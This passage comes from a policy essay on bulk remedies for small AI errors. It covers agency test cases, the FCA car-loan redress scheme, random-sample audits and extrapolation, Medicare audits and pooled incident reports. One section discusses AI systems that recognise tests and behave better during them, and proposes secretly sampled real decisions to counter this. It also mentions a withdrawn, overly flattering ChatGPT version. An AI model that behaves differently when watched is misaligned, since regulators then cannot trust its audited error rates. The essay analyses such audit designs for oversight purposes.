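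The agency would then choose a few typical claims and hear them in full, with expert evidence and the shop's records, while the others wait. If the question is scientific or new, ACUS advises having several adjudicators decide separate cases first, so that the agency can see which arguments hold up before it groups the rest.

How the test ruling affects the other claims depends on the procedure. In formal aggregation, one proceeding binds everyone in the group, as in a class action. In informal aggregation, each claimant keeps their own case and lawyer, and the ruling only influences their outcome. The agency can give a ruling more force by declaring it a precedent or by writing the answer into a regulation. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a regulation to settle whether suitable jobs exist for someone of a given age, education,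 work experience and physical capacity, a question that came up constantly in disability hearings. Officials now look up the answer in a table, and claimants can still argue that the table doesn't fit them.

The last step is to pay by formula. If the shop wrongly deducted the same fee from everyone, each customer gets $12. If the losses vary, the agency estimates each one from facts on record, such as the price and the date. Medicare's appeals office has gone further, applying the average result from a sample of hearings to the remaining claims.

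### The vaccine court's autism cases

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. In the early 2000s, many families began filing claims that vaccines had caused their children's autism, eventually about 5,000 in all. The first full hearing took 12 days. At that rate, hearing every claim separately would have kept the program's eight special masters, who act as its judges, busy for about thirty years.

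In July 2002 the program opened the Omnibus Autism Proceeding instead. Families joined with a short standard petition, and a committee of their lawyers gathered documents and experts for all of them. The lawyers' first theory was that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine combined with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some other vaccines, caused autism. Their second was that thimerosal alone did. Three special masters each heard one child's case on each theory. All three rejected the first theory in February 2009 and the second in March 2010. Large epidemiological studies had also found no link between vaccines and autism.

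The rulings didn't formally bind the other families, who could still present new evidence or leave the program and sue in an ordinary court. Few had anything to add, and nearly all the remaining claims were dismissed or withdrawn. Six decisions had in effect resolved about 5,000 claims. Because three people decided each theory, one person's mistake was less likely to determine the outcome for everyone.

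However, the process took almost eight years. That would be a serious problem for claims about AI, because companies replace their models much faster. Google moved its AI Overviews to a newer model between two accuracy tests four months apart. An agency that waited for a question to mature would often rule on a system that no longer existed. The ruling could still compensate past victims if the company had kept its records, but it might do little for current users.

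### Repayment without a complaint

Test cases help only people who have filed a claim. If an agency heard only from the shop's few complainants, it would return no more than the $3,000 a month the complaint desk already pays. A regulator can return much more by ordering the company to find the people it harmed.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed a scheme of this kind for car loans. Lenders had paid commission to the dealers who arranged the loans, often without making this clear to customers. Some dealers could earn more by raising a customer's interest rate. The scheme covers 12.1 million agreements from 2007 to 2024, with an average payment of about £830, according to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). Lenders must check their records for customers who never complained but are probably owed money, and contact them.

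For most customers, the payment is the average of the commission and an estimate of what the customer lost. For loans since April 2014, the estimate assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower than the one the customer paid, so nobody has to work out what rate each customer could have negotiated. Suppose a borrower paid £2,000 in interest and the dealer received £700 in commission. The estimated loss is roughly £340, so the payment is about £520, before interest and any cap.

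The scheme still relies on people to respond, and the FCA expects 75% of eligible customers to claim. That figure is only a forecast, but it is far above the 9% claim rate in the median US class settlement.

Lenders don't yet have to pay anything under the scheme. Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged it in the Upper Tribunal, which suspended parts of it in July 2026. The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (2026). The FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026) says payments should begin in 2027 if the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final policy introducing a motor finance redress scheme* (2026) explains that the FCA split the scheme by loan date so that a legal challenge wouldn't delay compensation on the newer loans. Payments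 on both sets of loans are now on hold anyway.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got money to customers sooner in its case against Amazon. It sued in 2023, accusing the company of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. Within 90 days, Amazon had to automatically refund up to $51 in fees to each customer who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Other customers had to file a claim.

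Low use is a rough sign that someone never wanted the membership. Under this test, Amazon pays people who chose Prime and then forgot about it, and leaves out people who joined by accident but watched a few films. But Amazon could apply the test to millions of accounts without asking anyone to remember how they had signed up.

### Finding the shop's underpaid customers

The shop could be more precise than Amazon. If its logs are complete, an agency could order it to run the past year's 120 million decisions through a corrected program and credit each underpaid customer's card. If the program worked perfectly, 600,000 payments would return the full $7.2 million.

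The corrected program would make mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90% of a month's 50,000 underpayments but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the correct refunds. Then 45,000 customers get back what they lost, and 9,950 others get $12 that the shop didn't owe them. These unnecessary payments cost the shop about $119,000. Having staff check every flagged refund first, at $5 a check, would cost about $275,000, so the shop would spend less by paying without checking.

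The result would be much worse if the shop had deleted its individual records. Suppose it knew only that 3% of the month's 1 million refunds to customers writing in a second language were $12 too low. A formula could spread the $360,000 owed over all of these refunds, at 36 cents each. The shop would pay the right total, but each underpaid customer would recover only 3% of their loss. Requiring the shop to keep its logs for a year or two would probably help these customers more than any improvement in the formula.

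Good records also matter because running a scheme can be expensive. Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts* puts the non-redress costs of the motor finance scheme at £1.6 billion, on top of £7.5 billion in compensation. That is about £130 for each eligible agreement, which may be reasonable when the average payment is £830 but would make no sense for a $12 refund. Some of the cost presumably comes from tracing old documents held by brokers. The shop would need a cheap, almost entirely automatic process.

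### Unusual cases and mistakes in the formula

When an agency decides claims in bulk, each person loses some of their chance to explain their own situation. That loss matters a great deal to a family seeking lifelong care for a child, but much less to someone who has lost $12, because nobody would have held a hearing over $12 anyway.

The objection has more force when a small error causes a larger loss. A customer whose refund was $12 short might have overdrawn their bank account and paid a $35 fee, which the formula would ignore. ACUS suggests letting people opt out where appropriate and holding "fairness hearings" at which anyone affected can criticise the proposed remedy. An agency could also treat the automatic payment as a minimum and let customers claim the rest separately. By contrast, some UK lenders are making early offers that must match the FCA's scheme, but a customer who accepts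 one gives up any further claim, according to Wraight's *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* (2026).

Formulas are much more dangerous when an agency uses them to take money away. Australia's robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which gave wrong figures for people with irregular work. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. An agency repaying customers can be generous in doubtful cases, but one collecting debts should check them individually.

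Sant'Ambrogio and Zimmerman acknowledge that grouping claims increases the consequences of a mistake, and a recent FCA error is an example. On November 26, 2026, the FCA said it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% figure. Wraight reports that the average effect is less than £10 per agreement. The error is trivial for one agreement, but at £10 for each of the 12.1 million agreements it would total £121 million. The true total must be smaller, because the 17% applies only to loans since April 2014.

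The FCA found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges and asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). A regulator can correct one formula for everybody, whereas the same mistake made in millions of separate decisions might never be noticed. But customers with £10 at stake have no reason to check the formula, so this works only if somebody else has one.

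### Agencies that depend on the companies they regulate

The FCA relies on lenders to find the affected customers and calculate how much they owe. It also wants car loans to remain widely available, which gives it a reason to keep lenders' compensation costs manageable. After consulting on the scheme, the FCA cut the number of eligible agreements from 14.2 million to 12.1 million and the expected compensation from £8.2 billion to £7.5 billion.

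Consumer Voice says the scheme underpays customers to protect lenders. International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme* reports the group's allegation that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested there would be adverse consequences if the group sued. The FCA disputes this account of the conversation and has questioned whether the group was open about its commercial interests. Lenders make the opposite complaint, that the regulator "worked backwards" to justify compensation (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*).

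Outside scrutiny of the FCA's figures is a better safeguard than criticism from both sides, which doesn't show that the FCA chose the right amount. The tribunal has ordered the regulator to disclose more about its calculations and will allow expert evidence, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*.

An agency would depend on the shop in much the same way. The shop would write the corrected program, and it could save money by defining an underpayment narrowly. The agency would need its own definition and access to some of the refunds the shop had left unchanged.

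### Limits on what agencies can order

The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury, so it could probably order a US shop to stop underpaying refunds. Getting the money back would be harder because the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), took away the commission's usual way of obtaining refunds in court. The Amazon case could still go ahead because a specific law covers online subscriptions.

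Without a law or rule of that kind, the FTC must first win an order against the practice, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. An honest software mistake would not meet this test, however many customers it affected. A shop that knew about the underpayments and left them in place would have a weaker defense.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, order compensation and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It could therefore order a British version of the shop to make automatic refunds, as long as the underpayments broke consumer law.

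### AI errors with and without a responsible agency

Existing agencies are best placed to deal with AI errors that cost people money and leave a record.

| AI error | Agency that could act in bulk | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UK shop's assistant underpays refunds | Competition and Markets Authority | It must show a breach of consumer law |
| US shop's assistant underpays refunds | Federal Trade Commission | An honest mistake may not lead to refunds |
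| UK banks' AI systems miscalculate charges | Financial Conduct Authority | Companies can tie up a scheme in litigation |
| A government algorithm miscalculates benefits | The benefit agency itself | It would be judging its own system |
| A screening tool discriminates against applicants for US federal jobs | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Its class procedure doesn't cover private employers |
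| A search engine or chatbot gives false answers | Usually none | Nobody knows who relied on them |

The gaps in access to agency procedures can be arbitrary. Someone whom hiring software rejects for a federal job can use the employment commission's class procedure. The commission considers this procedure indispensable given the number of claims it handles, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). But someone whom the same software rejects for a job at a private company has to go to court, as the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have done. Data protection authorities in the EU can order a company to change how it handles personal data, but they can't award compensation.

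No agency is clearly responsible for a wrong museum date in a search summary, or for a chatbot that gradually confirms someone's false beliefs. A legislature could create one, as Congress did for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine program had medical records and a list of recognised injuries to work from, and an agency for chatbot errors would usually have nothing comparable.

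## The case for auditing random samples and penalising the error rate

Lawsuits and repayment schemes depend on identifying the people a system has harmed. Nobody can identify the people harmed when a search engine gives a wrong museum date, but a regulator can check a random sample of its answers and penalise the company according to the share that are wrong. Random selection also finds errors that nobody noticed or complained about. An auditor who checked 2,000 of the shop's refunds at random would expect to find 10 underpayments, and could use them to estimate the total underpayment.

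Extrapolation means applying the error rate in a sample to all the decisions the sample was drawn from, which greatly increases the bill. Ten underpayments of $12 in a sample come to $120, but the same error rate across 10 million refunds comes to $600,000.

### How large a sample needs to be

The precision of a sample depends on how many cases the auditor checks and hardly at all on how many decisions the company makes. Statisticians measure it with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the true one:

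standard error = √[ (N − n)/N × p(1 − p)/n ]

Here p is the true error rate, n is the number of cases checked and N is the number of decisions. N matters only through (N − n)/N, the share of decisions that nobody checked. For 2,000 checks and an error rate of 0.5%, the standard error is 0.158 percentage points whether the shop makes 10 million decisions or a billion. If it made only 20,000, the auditor would check a tenth of them and the standard error would still be 0.150. The same term appears in CMS's rules for auditing private insurers, *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.

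The number of checks matters much more, although the returns diminish. An auditor has to check four times as many cases to halve the standard error.

When errors are rare, an exact binomial bound is more reliable. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding k or fewer errors is the sum, for every i from 0 to k, of

[n! ÷ (i! (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. At any higher rate, the auditor would be less likely to find so few errors. If the auditor finds no errors, the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. A clean sample of 2,000 refunds therefore rules out error rates above about 0.15%, but the shop could still be underpaying up to 15,000 customers a month. To show that a chatbot reinforces delusions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, an auditor would need to check about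 30,000 conversations and find no cases.

A lower bound is the smallest error rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The one-sided 90% lower bound is the rate at which an auditor would have only a 10% chance of finding at least as many errors as they did. The table applies both bounds to the refund example, assuming each sample contains exactly 1 error in 200.

| Refunds checked | Errors found | 90% lower bound | Monthly loss at the lower bound | 90% upper bound | Monthly loss at the upper bound |
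|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.05% | $63,000 | 1.93% | $2.3 million |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.31% | $373,000 | 0.77% | $920,000 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.44% | $524,000 | 0.57% | $684,000 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.48% | $576,000 | 0.52% | $625,000 |

A regulator who charges only the lower bound will overcharge the shop in at most one audit out of ten, but the shop will usually pay too little. For a true loss of $600,000, it would pay $373,000 with 2,000 checks and $524,000 with 20,000. If each check cost $5, the larger sample would cost an extra $90,000 and raise the charge by about $151,000.

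The regulator could instead base the bill on the best estimate. About 96% of the time, a sample of 2,000 would contain between 4 and 16 errors, so the bill would be between $240,000 and $960,000. A company audited only once could therefore pay much more or much less than it should, purely by chance. For a company audited every month, the high and low bills would tend to cancel out, and it would pay roughly the right total over a few years. The lower bound therefore seems best suited to occasional audits and the best estimate to regular ones.

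Larger samples don't correct reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 correct refunds, they will add about two false errors to the ten real ones in a sample of 2,000, which raises the estimated loss by $120,000. When a reviewer finds that a medical record doesn't support a diagnosis, CMS sends the record to a second reviewer, and to a third if the first two disagree. This protects insurers from false findings, but a record that passes its first review isn't reviewed again, so the procedure probably misses some real errors.

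### Penalties for companies that usually escape an audit

A company that expects to escape most audits has little to fear from a bill that merely equals the harm. The economist Gary Becker made the general point in 1968, in a paper on crime. What deters an offender is the size of the penalty combined with the chance of having to pay it, so a rare penalty must be larger. In 1998 the legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied this reasoning to punitive damages:

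penalty = harm ÷ probability of having to pay

Suppose a regulator audits one company in ten each month, and one company's AI errors lose its customers $600,000 a month. If the company had to repay only that loss when audited, it would pay an average of $60,000 a month and keep $540,000. If the penalty were ten times the loss, it would owe $6 million each time the regulator audited it, for an average of $600,000 a month, equal to the harm.

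A regulator who chooses companies by lottery knows the exact probability that a wrongdoer will escape, whereas courts usually have to guess it, so the multiplier is far easier to justify. The multiplier will still be too high if the company also has to pay for the same errors through a class action, because its real chance of paying is then higher than one in ten.

Large multipliers also lead to very different penalties for similar companies. Suppose there are ten identical shops and a regulator can make 20,000 checks. If the regulator checks 2,000 refunds at each shop and charges the lower bound, every shop pays about $373,000. If it checks 20,000 refunds at one shop and multiplies the lower bound by ten, that shop pays $5.24 million and the others pay nothing. The average penalty rises to $524,000, which is closer to the harm, but one shop pays for the errors of all ten. A small company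 might go bankrupt before paying the full penalty, and the part it could never pay adds nothing to deterrence.

US courts are wary of large multipliers in punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ruling concerned private lawsuits, and a penalty that a legislature has fixed in advance would face a different test, but a company would still cite the ruling to challenge such a penalty.

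When each error is trivial, it is probably better to audit a small sample from every large company than to audit a few companies and multiply the penalty. Checking 2,000 cases gives an equally useful estimate of the error rate for a shop with 10 million refunds and a search engine with billions of answers. The regulator would still need to put a price on each type of wrong answer.

Consequences can also escalate without larger fines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether staff at AI companies understand selected pieces of the research they direct. A failed audit would pause work on that piece, and repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's permission to release anything. A regulator could similarly restrict use of the refund assistant after several bad samples.

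### Extrapolation in Medicare

Medicare has used extrapolation for decades to recover overpayments from doctors, hospitals and home care agencies. A contractor reviews a random sample of a provider's past claims, works out how much Medicare overpaid on them and applies the result to the rest. The contractor normally demands the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the total overpayment. The provider can contest the sampling method or any of the sampled claims, and a successful challenge to one claim also reduces the amount demanded for the unreviewed claims.

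Since 2003, US law has allowed Medicare contractors to extrapolate only if they find a "sustained or high level of payment error", or if educating the provider has failed to correct the problem. The agency's manual lists an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as one sign of a high level. The refund assistant's error rate is a hundredth of that. A similar law for AI systems would have to cover sustained errors even at low rates, or set a much lower threshold for a high level, because an error rate that looks negligible in a medical billing audit can cost shoppers $7.2 million a year.

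Home care providers challenged extrapolation in *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991), arguing that the Medicare statute entitled them to a decision on each claim. A federal appeals court ruled against them, finding that the statute neither required nor prohibited sampling and deferring to the government's reading. It also considered the process fair, since a representative sample carried a fairly low risk of error and providers could contest the results. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to federal agencies in this way, though it left earlier rulings standing. An agency that began extrapolating today without clear permission from Congress would take a bigger legal risk.

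In Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount to cover each member, and more for members with serious diagnoses. An insurer that reports a diagnosis the medical records don't support is overpaid. A January 2026 memo, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), cites federal estimates of about $17 billion in such overpayments each year. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, audits the reported diagnoses to recover this money, but the last significant recovery through these audits was for payments made in 2007.

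For many years CMS collected only the overpayments it found in its samples. Under a 2023 rule, it would have extrapolated from those samples, starting with payments for 2018 (Federal Register, 2023). CMS estimated that this could recover $4.7 billion, according to *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* in the trade publication Becker's.

The insurer Humana sued, mainly over CMS's comparison of checked records with unchecked ones rather than over the sampling. CMS had set the payment for each diagnosis using claims from ordinary Medicare, which nobody had checked against medical records. If those claims also contained false diagnoses, some of the patients counted as sick were healthier and cheaper to treat, and the payment for each diagnosis was too low. Insurers would then lose money if CMS checked only the insurers' records. In 2012 CMS had promised to adjust for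 this, but the 2023 rule dropped the adjustment.

In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas threw the rule out in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025) because CMS had changed its reasons for dropping the adjustment without giving the public fair notice. The court didn't decide whether CMS needed the adjustment or whether extrapolation was lawful in itself. The government appealed in November 2025, and the Fifth Circuit scheduled argument in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) for October 5, 2026. No ruling has been reported since.

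In the meantime, CMS has designed its audits of 2024 payments so that it could extrapolate from them later. It will check between 35 and 200 members for each insurance contract and collect only the overpayments it finds for those members, but it reserves the right to charge the rest "if legally permissible". It chose the members at random from those whose records its models predicted would contain the largest errors, so any extrapolation would apply only to that group.

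If CMS does extrapolate, it will charge the full average estimate as long as the 90% lower bound is above zero. This is much tougher than the usual practice in ordinary Medicare. If the shop had 10 underpayments in a sample of 2,000 refunds, it would owe $600,000 under the Medicare Advantage method and $373,000 under the ordinary one. The difference matters most for small samples, where the lower bound can be a small fraction of the estimate.

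A federal audit of one Humana contract in Louisiana shows how much money depends on the legal dispute. According to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), the auditors found just over $550,000 in overpayments in their sample and estimated more than $10 million for all similar diagnoses in 2017 and 2018. They recommended recovering only about half of the estimated total, because even the 2023 rule didn't permit extrapolation for 2017. Recovering only the overpayments in the sample would have returned about a twentieth of that total. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that audits of two other plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

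### Courts and statistical proof

Courts have been less willing to accept samples in private lawsuits. In *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas judge faced about 2,300 asbestos claims and held trials for 160 of them. He then awarded each remaining plaintiff the average for their disease. In 1998 a federal appeals court overturned the plan. It held that Texas law required proof of causation and damages for each person, and that the company had a right to have a jury decide those questions.

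Another appeals court had accepted sampling two years earlier. In *Hilao v. Marcos*, victims of torture, killings and disappearances under the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos sued his estate. A court-appointed official examined 137 randomly chosen claims out of 9,541, found 6 of them invalid and used the results to recommend about $767 million in compensation for the whole group. The appeals court reasoned that the estate had an interest in the total it owed, but not in how the victims divided it.

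In *Hilao*, 4% of the 137 sampled claims were invalid. By the exact binomial bound, the rate among all the claims could plausibly have been as high as 8%, which is fairly precise for a sample of that size. The amounts were probably less certain, because the court also had to average the values of the claims, which varied from person to person.

The Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). A lower court had suggested trying a sample of the women's discrimination claims, then using the share that succeeded and the average award to calculate the total for the remaining claims. The justices unanimously rejected this "Trial by Formula", because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim for back pay.

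*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) showed that the Court hadn't banned samples. Workers at a pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which the company hadn't recorded. Their expert filmed 744 examples and estimated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21.25 in another. The Court allowed the class to use these averages because each worker could have relied on the same evidence in an individual lawsuit.

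This test would help few of the shop's customers. The pork workers did similar tasks and all lost some time, so an average was useful evidence about each of them. The shop decides 199 out of 200 refunds correctly, and a sample showing this is almost no evidence that it underpaid any particular customer. Tyson had failed to keep records, but the sample would be just as weak for a refund customer if the shop had deleted its own.

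A public penalty based on the error rate avoids this difficulty. If a law forbids a shop from underpaying more than 1 refund in 1,000, exceeding that rate is itself the violation, and the regulator doesn't have to show who lost money. Repaying customers would still require a separate scheme. A US regulator might also have to persuade a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the financial markets regulator have a right to a jury trial before it can impose a civil penalty. The ruling doesn't prevent a jury from hearing evidence based on a sample, but it could make routine monthly penalties much slower.

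### Approval with an expiry date

A regulator could also require companies to show that a system has a low error rate before they use it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that an AI system should count as meeting a legal standard only if its failure rate is below a stated limit, for a stated mix of situations and until a stated date. The company would file a "conformance claim" that specifies the exact version of the system (including its prompts and tools), the situations it will face, the maximum failure rate, the level of confidence and a fallback that takes over when the claim lapses.

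Suppose the shop claims that its assistant underpays fewer than 1% of refunds. An auditor checks 2,000 decisions and approves the claim only if the 95% upper bound on the error rate is no higher than 1%, which allows up to 12 errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time. The shop's assistant, whose true error rate is 0.5%, would pass about 79% of the time. With 20,000 checks, it would almost certainly pass.

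Using the upper bound counts uncertainty against the company, whereas ordinary Medicare's use of the lower bound counts it in the company's favour. A company therefore has a reason to pay for a larger sample when it must prove its system is good enough, and to resist one when its penalty is based on the lower bound. Passing would show only that the system is good enough for customers as a whole, since proving the same for each small group would take a much larger sample.

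The approval would end on its expiry date, or earlier if monitoring raised an alarm or the company changed the system. Google would have needed a new approval when it moved its AI Overviews to a newer model. DeVadoss argues that running a system after its approval expires could count as negligence in itself, because the company would be breaking a duty it had filed with the regulator. He contrasts this approach with the EU's AI Act, which requires a check before a high-risk system goes on sale and another after a substantial modification but sets no confidence level for the failure rate.

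### Penalties for misdescribing the traffic

If an auditor samples cases according to the company's own description of its users, the company has a reason to overstate the share of easy cases. A tenth of the shop's customers write in a second language, and the assistant underpays 3% of their refunds, compared with 1 in 450 refunds to other customers. If the shop claimed that only 2% of its customers were in this group, and the auditor sampled accordingly, the audit's expected error rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.28%.

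DeVadoss would compare the declared mix with records of real use and charge a penalty based on the quadratic score. For each real case, the score takes the difference between each category's declared share and the outcome (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results. The average score is lowest when the company tells the truth. The shop would average 0.18 if it declared the correct 10% and 0.1928 if it declared 2%.

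If the regulator charged $10 million times the score, this lie would cost the shop an extra $128,000. A claim of 6% would cost only $32,000 extra, because halving the misstatement cuts the added penalty to a quarter. Small lies are therefore cheap, and deVadoss proves that in general no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice. The penalty only limits how much error the company can hide:

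hidden error ≤ ½ × (highest error rate − lowest error rate) × √(number of categories × value of approval ÷ penalty weight)

The penalty weight multiplies the score. If it were ten times the value of approval, the shop could hide up to 0.62 percentage points of error under the formula, more than its whole error rate. The guarantee is too weak to be much use here, though companies may hide far less than this maximum.

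In deVadoss's simulations, which covered 500 invented deployments with eight types of situation each, companies facing no penalty reported the true mix of situations in only 2.4% of deployments. Systems whose true failure rate was above the limit won approval 46% of the time. With a penalty weight of ten times the value of approval, that approval rate fell to 0.21%, almost the same as if every company had told the truth. All his evidence is synthetic, and he didn't test any real AI system. A real regulator would also need access to the usage records, which deVadoss expects cloud providers and app stores to supply.

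### Audits drawn secretly from real decisions

AI systems can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests, and language models may do it without anyone intending it. DeVadoss suggests auditing real decisions, so that the system has no separate test to recognise.

Before the month begins, the auditor randomly chooses which of the assistant's refund decisions to check, perhaps the 4,012th and the 61,950th, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. The commitment hides the list but makes any later change to it detectable. After the month ends, the auditor reviews the chosen decisions and publishes the list, so the shop can confirm that the auditor didn't pick the worst cases afterwards.

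DeVadoss calculated how much secrecy could matter when auditing a system that fails 6% of the time when the limit is 5%. He assumed that each audit covered 400 cases and that the system failed 60% less often when it recognised a test. The system would pass 74% of audits if it recognised every test, 8.7% if it recognised half of them, and 0.2% if the audits used secretly chosen real cases.

The method should work well for refunds, because the shop keeps a record that an auditor can check later. It would be harder to use for medical advice, where a reviewer may need to know what the patient did next. The company also mustn't control the reviewers because, as deVadoss acknowledges, a company can defeat the audit by deciding which sampled outcomes count as failures, even if the auditor chose the sample secretly.

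### Error budgets for repeated tests

A company that changes its system often will need many audits, and a bad system may eventually pass one by luck. If each audit has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable system, a company that submits such systems 24 times has a 71% chance of at least one approval. An error budget limits the risk of false approval across the whole series, not just in each audit.

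One simple budget halves the permitted risk of a false approval with each audit, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the audits soon become too strict for good systems to pass. Alpha-investing, an older statistical method, adjusts the budget according to results. Each approval increases the risk the company may take in later audits, and each failure reduces it. The method is designed to control the proportion of approvals that are false, not the chance of any false approval.

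DeVadoss simulated series of 24 audits in which 70% of the systems were acceptable and the rest failed exactly at the limit.

| Method | Acceptable systems approved | Series with at least one false approval | Approximate share of approvals that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Start again at 5% each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

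DeVadoss favours alpha-investing over starting again at 5%, which he says guarantees nothing. In his simulation, however, starting again did slightly better on all three measures. Alpha-investing has the advantage that its guarantee would still hold if a company submitted mostly bad systems, a case the simulation doesn't test. A regulator would have to apply the budget to the whole company, or the company could register the same assistant under several names and get a new budget for each.

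Even within a single audit, a tester who checks the error rate after every hundred cases and stops when it looks good will approve too many bad systems. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a type of failure that hasn't yet appeared in testing. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks the results. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the bound from a standard method that allows only one check. The method doesn't measure how often known errors recur, so an auditor would still need a separate estimate of the refund assistant's error rate.

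## The case for pooling reports and watching the rate of harm

An auditor who checks a random sample has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. People who use a system may notice problems the auditor never thought to look for, but someone has to examine their complaints together to find a pattern. If all underpaid customers were equally likely to complain, about 150 of the shop's 250 complaints a month would come from the 10% of customers who write in a second language.

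Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose pooling reports as part of overseeing AI. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when they reveal a certain kind of problem. For example, a hospital might collect reports about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. If the reports showed that the tool kept making mistakes in its notes on visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital could alert the developer and give maternity staff temporary guidelines. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

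### Vaccine reports, aviation reports and news databases

The idea comes partly from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. One report of a heart problem proves little, since some people would have fallen ill anyway, so officials look for side effects that turn up more often than expected after a particular vaccine.

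Dai and colleagues also draw on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed it over to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, say this arrangement helped people trust the system. They also found that few reporting systems work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because the threat of a fine discourages reports. An employee who knows about a fault in the refund assistant might fear a fine, though a customer wouldn't, so a regulator may need a separate channel for staff.

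The best-known collections of AI incidents, by contrast, cover every kind of AI system and mostly record events that reached the press. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports, and the OECD's monitor has gathered over 17,000 incidents from the news. One entry describes the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Because it concerns the decision to use the software, nobody could combine it with other entries to estimate how often the software fails.

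An agency can collect the right kind of consumer complaints and still miss patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned and requires them to respond. Academics have found worrying trends by studying the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from analysing the database as a whole.

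Researchers can also pool complaints that people never meant as reports. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and found 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms or fears about them. Some described problems that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But when the researchers checked 50 of the selected posts, only 70% were about AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more educated than the general public, and nobody knows how many of them use each AI system. The method therefore seems better for discovering kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are.

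Social media complaints did help persuade OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. But Dai and colleagues point out that the problem affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. A refund that is $12 short affects fewer people and doesn't make for a funny post.

### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

The number of reports alone reveals little about risk, because nobody knows what fraction of harmed people report. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, get around part of this problem by comparing groups. They divide a group's share of the reports by its share of the users to find how over-represented it is. Then:

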